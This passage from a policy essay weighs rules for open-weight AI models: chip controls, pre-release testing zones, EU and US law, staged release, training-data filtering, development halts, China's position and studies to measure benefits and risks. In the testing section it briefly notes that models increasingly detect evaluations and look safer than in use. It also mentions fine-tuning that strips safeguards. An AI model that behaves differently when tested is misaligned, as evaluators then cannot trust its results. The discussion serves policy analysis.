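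Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Chips are the most obvious candidate. Limiting chip sales slows the training of new models without taking existing ones away from anyone, but the limits are hard to enforce. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Moonshot released Kimi K3 that month and a much stronger version in October, so the controls had at most slowed it down.

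### Testing above a threshold

A testing rule allows the release of most models and blocks those that prove dangerous. OpenAI asked Congress for such a rule in September. According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company wanted requirements based on capability, with independent assessment and an evaluation that a model must pass before release.

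The most detailed plan for open models is the risk management framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026. It covers only open models whose dangerous abilities approach the frontier, so it would not affect the small models that make up most downloads. Developers place each model in one of three zones:

- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that someone has modified for misuse. The developer publishes the weights with ordinary documentation.
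- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer releases the model in stages, gives access to approved users, or offers it through an API while it decides about the weights.
- Red: the model crosses a line that the developer has set in advance for a particular danger, such as biological weapons. The developer suspends the release.

Tse and colleagues argue that capability limits should be lower for open models than for closed ones. Suppose a regulator scores models' hacking ability from 0 to 100 and lets companies sell access to closed models that score up to 60, because it expects filters and account bans to stop some attackers. An open model scores 55 as published, but 65 after an attacker fine-tunes it. The regulator should judge the model by the 65, and it may also want a limit below 60 because there is no provider to run filters or ban accounts.

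The zones also depend on how well a society can defend itself. A model that could help someone make a virus might be in the yellow zone if DNA suppliers check their orders and in the red zone if they don't. This is sensible, but Tse and colleagues give no formula for combining a model's ability, its likely users and the available defences, so two companies could put the same model in different zones. They also leave out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Z.ai, which publishes frontier models, co-wrote the framework and decides for itself whether to follow it.

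Few developers test open models this thoroughly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. The practices are the reviewers' own proposal, not an agreed standard, but the review is still strong evidence that voluntary testing falls well short of what specialists recommend. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can therefore freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

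A mandatory test would be a small burden on users if it were quick and applied only to models near the frontier. Tse and colleagues suggest scaling the test to the model's capability, with outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones and a simplified check for those far behind. An expensive test for every model would keep some developers from publishing, mostly universities and small companies.

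A model that passes a safety test may still be dangerous. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a model may look safer in the test than it is in use. A developer or attacker can also train a model further after it passes, as Z.ai did when it turned GLM-5.2 into the far more dangerous GLM-5.3. Testers can train a copy themselves to see how capable it could become, but a well-funded group with a better method or more computing power could make it more capable still.

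If a model proves dangerous after publication, hosting sites are the main remaining point of control. They could remove the model or ask who is downloading it. But Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find and remove models that break their existing rules, and a derivative under a new name is harder to find than the original.

### European and American law

The European Union's AI Act already exempts developers from some documentation duties if they publish a model under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 90 billion weights, like the one at the Magdeburg hospital, would take about 8 × 10²⁴ operations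 to train on 15 trillion tokens, just below the threshold. A model with 400 billion weights trained on the same number of tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above it.

A developer above the threshold must evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open models after release, and recommends that they concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning users about risks.

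According to Tse and colleagues, anyone who modifies a model enough to significantly change its abilities or systemic risk takes on a provider's duties. The clinic that fine-tunes a model on a few hundred notes would change it far too little to qualify. A company that trained an open model to break into networks might qualify, but a criminal who did the same would not report it. European law therefore stops few current uses of open models, and its effect on risk depends on developers who want to do business in Europe.

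The United States has no comparable law. In early December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, described by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Each would affect open weights differently:

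- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. For an open-weight model, this is the last moment at which a refusal can work.
- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. In July's version, duties depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A rule of that kind spares small laboratories, but it could also miss a small company that takes a very capable Chinese model and trains it further.
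- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If courts applied this to copies on other people's machines, an open-weight developer would be liable for behaviour it could neither see nor correct. Its safest choice would be to keep the weights private, so the clause could suppress open release without mentioning it.

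Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has separately given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Developers can stage a release without a law requiring it, as Z.ai did in August. It announced GLM-5.3 on the 14th but held back the weights to strengthen its safeguards, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum*). Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, and other users then got access through an API. Z.ai published the weights on the 28th.

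The delay cost users little. If a model is worth $1 billion a year to people who need the weights, a two-week delay costs them about $38 million. Users who could work through the API lost less. The partners did not need their own copies, so the scheme also avoided the kind of leak that ended Meta's vetted release of LLaMA.

The benefit was probably small too, since volunteers could fix only a fraction of the flaws in Z.ai's ledger in two weeks. Even if Z.ai did strengthen the safeguards, Anthropic's researchers later got past them most of the time with simple techniques.

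Z.ai had also announced the publication date in advance. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but it is unclear what result would have made the company postpone the release. A delay works as a test only if some result can stop the release. Otherwise, a two-week delay only gives defenders a very short time to prepare.

Z.ai replaced the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, with its own licence. A licence can restrain a company that fears a lawsuit, but it does little to stop anyone else. As an example, Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that their licence prohibited.

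A longer delay would reduce risk more, but only if competitors also waited. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 until November 2019, but two researchers at Brown University had already published their own model of the same size in August. By autumn 2026, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek were all releasing open models with strong hacking skills, so if one of them waited six months alone, it would probably lose its customers to the other two.

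### Removing dangerous material from training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested how well filtering the training data protects an open model. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material relevant to biological threats removed. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, as an attacker would. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

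This is among the best evidence that a safeguard can survive publication. By contrast, Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers used leading methods to make a trained model "unlearn" something, then undid the effect by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

*Deep Ignorance* also has limits. The filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it into the prompt, so an attacker with the right papers or a search tool could get round much of the protection. A well-funded group could fine-tune on far more than the 300 million tokens tested. The models were about 1/400 the size of Kimi K3, and a larger model may work out more of what the filter removed. The researchers measured knowledge with test questions and did not study whether anyone could have made a weapon. Tse and colleagues add that nobody has established which training texts produce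 which abilities, so developers may remove too little or too much.

Filtering would also hurt some users more than others. A hospital that uses the model to draft letters would notice no difference, but a vaccine researcher might find that the model knew little about the viruses they study. The researcher could supply the missing papers in the prompt, but someone who wanted to misuse the model could do the same, which weakens the safeguard.

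Moonshot applied a related idea to hacking. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin reports the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open rival | 85.7% |
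| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The score rose by 47.7 points over Kimi K3 and would have risen by 57.2 without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

How much this hinders an attacker depends on the attack. Suppose the scores were the chances of success against any one flaw. An attacker who finds three flaws and needs only one to work would succeed almost as often with the released model (99.3%) as with the unrestricted one (99.9%). If the attacker had to exploit five flaws in a row to get through layered defences, the chance of success would be 35% with the released model and 61% with the unrestricted one. The removal therefore most helps organisations that already have good defences.

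Ordinary users seem to have lost little. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Security teams that use exploits to test their own systems did lose something, though they could switch to the DeepSeek model. Attackers could switch too, which is the main weakness of restraint by a single company. Moonshot did achieve its narrower aim of keeping its release from being the best of these open models at exploiting flaws, as the unrestricted version would have been.

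Moonshot's measure was also weaker than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. In its Kimi announcement, the company describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so the removal could not affect what Kimi K3 had already learned. Someone who downloads the weights can also train the model on hacking exercises to try to recover the missing 9.5 points. Moonshot's scores don't show how much that would cost.

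A government could require developers to filter their training data, but it would find it hard to check this without seeing the data. It could more easily test the finished model, including after fine-tuning, and let developers choose how to pass.

### Halting frontier development

A halt would let everyone keep their present models but stop the training of stronger ones. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). The milder SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

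The clinic, AI Singapore and Hugging Face's security team could all continue their present work under a halt, but they and everyone who uses closed models would lose future improvements. The total loss could therefore be far greater than under a rule on open weights alone, even though no user would have to give anything up on the first day. If AI was about to speed up the development of medicines, patients would bear much of this loss.

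A halt is also the only one of the six rules that deals directly with stronger models inside closed laboratories, such as the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. It would give maintainers a much better chance of clearing their backlog of unfixed flaws, because no stronger model would be adding to it.

During a halt, models already published would remain dangerous and could become more so. Further training of an existing model raised Kimi K3's score on Moonshot's exploitation test from 33.3% to 81%. A halt that limited only the initial training of new models would have allowed this. A halt that also covered further training would apply to many more organisations, including teams like AI Singapore's, unless officials set a limit high enough to exempt them.

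Open models would also catch up if the halt stopped only the leaders. Moonshot could keep improving its models until they reached the level where closed developers had stopped, which would take months at the recent pace. The capability lag would then be close to zero, but the lag would matter less than it does now because defenders would know in advance the most that any legal model could do.

### China's position

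All these rules work less well if Chinese companies keep publishing weights. The best open model in early December was Chinese, so attackers could still have used it even under a complete American ban on publishing weights. American users would have lost Ergo and its successors, and companies that wanted to run their own models would have had even more reason to choose Chinese ones.

The Chinese government has not committed to open release. In a speech on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but also for security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, sees an unresolved tension between these goals. The government could stop companies from publishing weights at any time, so it evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

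Webster lists several reasons for this tolerance. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors and talent to start-ups, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. Companies short of chips struggle to serve many users while training their next model, and publishing the weights lets others serve them. Cheap open models also threaten the business of expensive American ones, which may appeal to officials who resent the chip controls.

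Existing Chinese rules do little to limit publication. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they mainly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights. In more recent guidance, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses, according to Tse and colleagues.

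Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the state already monitors Chinese internet users closely and the most capable models need expensive hardware. He thinks officials would more plausibly act if open models made cyberattacks on China more dangerous. When he wrote in August, American and British testers had rated recent Chinese models well behind the leading American ones at hacking. By December, Britain's AISI had found Kimi K3.1 Pro about equal to Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Moonshot had published that model's weights in November without visible objection from Beijing, so either officials were willing to accept more risk than Webster's argument suggests or they had not yet reacted.

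A decision in Beijing to stop publication would limit the strongest open models more than any of the bills in Washington would. It would affect users outside China, since Chinese models account for most of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter. Those users would keep the models they had, but their next upgrade would have to come from a developer that is now months behind.

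## Which studies of real deployment would change the balance

The choice among these rules depends on quantities that nobody has measured well. The unknowns about benefits are how much of open models' value comes from the newest ones and how much of that value users could not replace. The main unknown about risks is how much a new release adds to what attackers can already do. Six kinds of study could help researchers measure these quantities better.

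| Study | Comparison | Main measure | Result favouring open release | Result favouring restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of systems in use | Recent open, older open and hosted models | Share of work that needs a recent, large open model | Much work has no substitute | Most work uses small or old models |
| Workplace trial | The same teams with each kind of model | Net value of finished work | The new open model is clearly best | An alternative is nearly as good |
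| Natural experiment | Users who lost or waited for a model, and users who did not | Work lost or moved | Large, lasting losses | Small, brief losses |
| Incident reports | Private copies and hosted models | Model behind each attack in a random sample | Few serious attacks use private copies | Many use recent private copies |
| Uplift trial | People with the new model, an older one or none | Success at harmless stand-in tasks | The new model adds little | The new model adds a lot |
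| Tracking of fixes | Projects with and without paid help | Dangerous flaws closed before open models can exploit them | Most are closed | Most are still open |

### Surveying systems in use

A useful survey would start from a random sample of organisations, because people who download models or answer a website's questionnaire are not typical. Each organisation would list the AI systems it runs and, for each one, give the model's size and release date, the task, where the model runs and what staff would use if they lost it.

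A study could use release dates to separate recent models from old ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence* does this roughly, by counting a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. It also counts at most one download of each model per user per day, which removes many automatic requests. But a download record does not include the task the model is used for.

Payment records give a hint about whether closed models could substitute for open ones. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, 96.4% of the American businesses that used platforms serving many companies' models, including open ones, also paid OpenAI or Anthropic in June 2026. Businesses on these platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times as much as the median business that paid for AI.

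Most of these firms therefore seem to use open models in addition to closed ones. If they lost the open model, they would still have a closed one, though it may not suit the work the open model does now. The payments company also cannot detect a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machine, because the hospital doesn't pay a platform to use it.

### A workplace trial, step by step

People often guess badly what they would do without a tool, so a trial would be better evidence than their answers. Suppose a public agency picks 60 software teams at random from companies that use AI agents. Twenty of the teams work on confidential code and may not send it to an outside service. Each team works for a month under each of these conditions, in random order:

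- the strongest open-weight model available when the trial starts, run on machines the company controls
- the strongest open-weight model of a year earlier, run the same way
- the best hosted closed model, if the company's rules allow it
- no AI model

Comparing each team with itself controls for differences in skill between teams. Every team uses the same agent software, and reviewers judge the code without knowing which model the team used. The main measure is the value of the work reviewers accept, minus the cost of staff time, computing and later repairs.

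Each team also needs time to adapt before the measurements begin. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models how experience with one model can make a company favour it, unless some of that experience carries over to a rival. A team that has used Qwen for a year might do worse with anything else at first. Researchers should record this initial drop in performance separately, because it happens only once.

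Suppose the results, as a monthly gain per team over working without AI, are as follows:

| | 40 teams that may use hosted models | 20 teams that may not |
|---|---|---|
| New open model | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Older open model | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Hosted closed model | $9,500 | not available |
| Loss without the new open model | $500 | $3,000 |
| Loss without any open model | $500 | $10,000 |

A rule that blocked only the new model would cost the 60 teams an average of $1,333 a month each, and a rule that removed every open model would cost them $3,667. The $1,333 is the benefit of the frontier release, and the remaining $2,333 is the benefit that older open models would still provide. A study that compared the new model only with using no AI would put its benefit at $10,000.

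Other results would favour one side much more clearly. If the older model had been worth $9,900, blocking the new one would have cost only $100 a team, and critics could fairly say that limiting new releases sacrifices almost nothing. If the older model had been worth $3,000 and the hosted one $6,000, the average loss would have been $5,000.

Sixty teams may be too few. If the loss varied between teams with a standard deviation of $4,000, the trial would measure the average loss to within about $1,000 either way, and halving that margin would take 240 teams. The analyst should use half of each team's tasks to identify its best alternative and the other half to estimate that alternative's value. Otherwise, lucky scores would make the chosen alternatives look better than they are and the loss look too small.

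The agency should repeat the trial every six months, comparing the same older model with the latest release each time. This would measure how fast the cost of a permanent cap grows. If the average loss rose from $1,333 to $4,000 in a year, a permanent cap would be much harder to justify than a three-month delay.

Economists now have to infer such values from people's choices. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates what developers gained as the best open models roughly halved their distance from the frontier. The gain was worth 18% of a year's paid revenue under one assumption about how developers respond to price and 49% under another. A trial would not need that assumption, but its results would depend on today's closed-model prices, which might rise if open competitors disappeared. Hospitals and translators would need separate trials.

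### The June withdrawal as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes what some people can use, and researchers compare them with similar people the event did not affect. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 looks like a good natural experiment because customers did not choose it and had no warning.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a commentator's study of OpenRouter traffic, reports that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the withdrawal to 17.6% two weeks later, while Z.ai's rose from zero to 6.7%. The commentator concludes that Z.ai's GLM models took most of the share Anthropic lost.

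The data do not support such a firm conclusion, because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 only four days after the withdrawal. Traffic to the older GLM-5.1 was below its usual level on the three full days between the two events, so there was no early rush to that model, although two of those days fell on a weekend. The zero is also misleading, because GLM-5.1 had more than 1% of traffic before the withdrawal, according to the commentator's own daily figures.

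Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5% in absolute terms, from 5.95 trillion to 5.63 trillion tokens a week. It had been about 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable 5 came out. Chinese models had also been gaining for months. Forkast, citing CNBC, reports that they had at least 30% of business tokens on OpenRouter every week from 8 February, compared with an average of 11% over the previous twelve months.

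A better study would follow individual accounts, comparing those that used Fable 5 in its first three days with those that spent similar amounts on Anthropic's other models, which stayed available. Both groups could try GLM-5.2, so its release should affect them about equally. If open models' share of tokens rose from 20% to 32% among the Fable users and from 20% to 29% among the others, the withdrawal would explain about 3 percentage points of the Fable users' 12-point rise.

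*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses suitable records from OpenRouter, which cover 6.9 million occasions when an account first tried a closed model and 11.5 million when one first tried an open model. By the twelfth week, the account was still using the model in 5.4% of the closed cases and 4.8% of the open ones. Since most people who try a model soon stop using it, a study of the withdrawal should run for at least twelve weeks.

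If many users moved to open models permanently, that would support the claim that these models are a valuable backup. The backup would look less important if most users returned to Anthropic's older models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* suggests the loss was small, because Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in the month after its return. But Fable 5 came back with usage limits, according to *Quantitative Analysis*, and these may have reduced demand.

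Studying a delayed release would come closer to showing what people lose when an open model is unavailable, which even a perfect study of June would not measure. When Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August, researchers could have compared users who needed the weights with users who could work through the API.

A developer could learn more by running a lottery. If 400 vetted organisations applied for a new model's weights, the developer could randomly choose 200 to receive them at once and have the other 200 wait three months, until the weights were published. The difference in completed work between the two groups would measure the work lost to the delay. The larger the difference, the stronger the case for quick release over longer testing. The developer would have to accept the risk that a recipient leaks the weights.

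*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) made a similar comparison within innovation contests, between phases in which entrants could see the leading solutions and phases in which they could not. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many record-breaking entries over the same length of time. This is decent evidence that sharing speeds up small improvements, but a count of records does not measure each one's value, and sharing a contest solution differs from publishing a model.

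### Incident reports that name the model

A record of which model attackers used would help show whether private copies add to the risk. Most public databases draw on news reports, so they can identify the model only if a journalist or investigator found out which one was used. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that media coverage misses unreported cases and gives too much weight to large, English-speaking companies. Its main analysis links each incident to the companies that provided and deployed the AI system, but not to the supplier of an underlying general-purpose model.

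Newer reporting schemes are more detailed. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) gives countries a common format. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, three of its criteria concern the model, including whether the incident involved one model or several interacting. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) offers a sample form with marked fields for the name and version of each system that may have contributed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) introduces a registry for failures of AI agents, with required fields on architecture, mechanism, control, agency and outcome.

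To inform the debate on open weights, a report should also state whether the model was derived from another model, and if so which one, and whether it ran on the developer's servers, a third-party host's or the attacker's own. Investigators should be free to answer "unknown" and should give evidence for any other answer.

A random sample of AI-assisted break-ins would reduce the detection bias that makes hosted models look more common in the record. Security firms could draw 200 cases from their files and investigate each with equal effort, without waiting for a provider to report one. Suppose they traced 20 to private copies of open models and 60 to hosted models, and could not identify the model in the other 120. The share involving private copies could then be anywhere from 10% to 70%. That range is too wide to settle much, but it is better than reporting 25%, which is 20 out of 80 and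 leaves out the unidentified cases.

If investigators seize a copy of a model, they can sometimes work out its origin from the weights. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests for whether two models descend from the same parent. Comparing two models takes little compute, but checking every model on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and the tests do not yet handle merged models well. They also don't help when the attacker leaves behind only stolen data.

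Mandatory reporting will not fill the gap by itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the European code of practice that commits developers to reconstructing, as far as they can, the chain of events behind a serious incident. Developers cannot do this when someone runs a copy of the model privately, because they have no logs of its use.

### Uplift trials at each level of capability

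The 2025 laboratory trial in biology compared language models only with internet access. To measure marginal risk, a new trial would also need a group using the best open model already public. Comparing that group's results with those of a group using the new model, with its safeguards removed, would show how much risk the release adds. Another group using a well-protected closed model would show how much help attackers could get without any open release.

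Such a trial needs many more people than the 153 in the 2025 trial. If 6% of participants succeed with the older model and 12% with the new one, researchers need about 360 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Separate trials should cover trained laboratory technicians, whom the 2025 trial left out.

Researchers need the result before the weights are public, so they could test a closed model as soon as it reaches a new level on a fixed set of biology tests and treat the result as a forecast for open models. If open models trail closed ones by as little in biology as in hacking, a three-month trial like the one in 2025 would leave little time for analysis, so researchers should recruit and train participants in advance.

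They should also decide beforehand how to interpret each result. For example, if the plausible range for the increase in success stayed below 25%, that could count in favour of release, and if it lay entirely above 50%, that could count against it. Any other result would call for a larger trial. These limits are only illustrations, and the right ones depend on how many people would attempt an attack, which no uplift trial can measure.

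### Repairs during the capability lag

Anthropic and Trail of Bits already count the flaws they report and the fixes that follow. Also recording what share of computers have installed each fix, and whether the newest open model can exploit the flaw, would show whether defenders are staying ahead of attackers.

Suppose a closed model finds 1,000 flaws in January, and an open model that can exploit 300 of them appears in June. If nearly all affected computers have fixes for 270 of the 300 by then, the lag between the two models has worked well for defenders. If they have fixes for only 60, attackers with the open model still have 240 flaws to exploit, and the case for a longer delay is strong. Researchers would have to keep the list of flaws secret until the fixes are in place.

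The same records could test whether paying engineers to repair flaws helps. If a funder can afford engineers for only 100 of 200 volunteer projects in the first year, it could choose the 100 at random. If the funded projects fix most of their dangerous flaws before open models catch up, paying for repairs might be a better policy than restricting releases. If the extra engineers make little difference, governments will need to slow the attackers instead.

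### NTIA's indicators two years later

In its 2024 *Recommendations* chapter, NTIA asked the government to keep a list of risks from future open models. Each risk would have one or more leading indicators (measurements that give early warning), a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. NTIA also wanted indicators of benefit for decisions that weigh benefits against risks. Public data now cover parts of this plan well but hardly cover others.

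| What NTIA wanted to track | What is available in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Time for open models to match closed ones | Repeated estimates by AISI, Epoch AI and others | Few measurements outside hacking and general ability |
| Abilities of leading closed models | Government and company tests | Little evidence from real laboratories |
| Breadth of adoption | Downloads, hosted tokens and business payments | Private use and its purpose |
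| Availability of dangerous materials | Model tests do not cover it | How often suppliers miss a dangerous order |
| Benefits | Prices, spending and users' opinions | Value compared with the best substitute |
| Thresholds tied to responses | Europe's computing threshold and developers' own limits | An agreed response to each level of danger |

The clearest success has been in measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones. In 2024, NTIA had to rely on public comments, in which estimates ranged from about six months to a year and a half and several organisations declined to give a general figure. Governments can now compare a new open model with earlier closed ones within weeks.

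Adoption data have improved too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* has a live dashboard as well as a history of downloads, though the dashboard relies on less precise public counts. Ramp publishes monthly figures on business spending. Neither source measures what users would lose under a restriction.

### Why the evidence will stay uneven

Companies hold most of the useful records, pay for some of the studies and have a stake in the results. Outsiders have no substitute for these records, but companies could give independent researchers confidential access to them. The researchers should register their method in advance and publish whatever they find.

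Success stories can mislead even when they are all true. Suppose 40 hospitals try an open model. It saves each doctor an hour a day in 10 of them, makes no difference in 20 and wastes an hour in the other 10. The average saving across hospitals is zero, but if only the successful hospitals publish, readers will believe that the model saves an hour. A register of trials that includes results from every hospital that started would prevent this.

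The hardest problem is timing. A team notices within weeks that a model saves it work, so a year-long study can measure the benefit quite well. But a catastrophe may happen once or never. At the usual 5% significance level, ruling out a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe would take about 300 years without one, and the models would have changed greatly long before then.

No study of deployment can therefore measure the final probability. Researchers can measure the earlier steps, such as how many more people succeed with a new model, how many dangerous orders suppliers catch and how many flaws are still unfixed when the model is released. Governments should decide beforehand which results would lead them to restrict or permit a release. If they wait for the harm to appear in the data, the benefits will seem better proven until a catastrophe happens.
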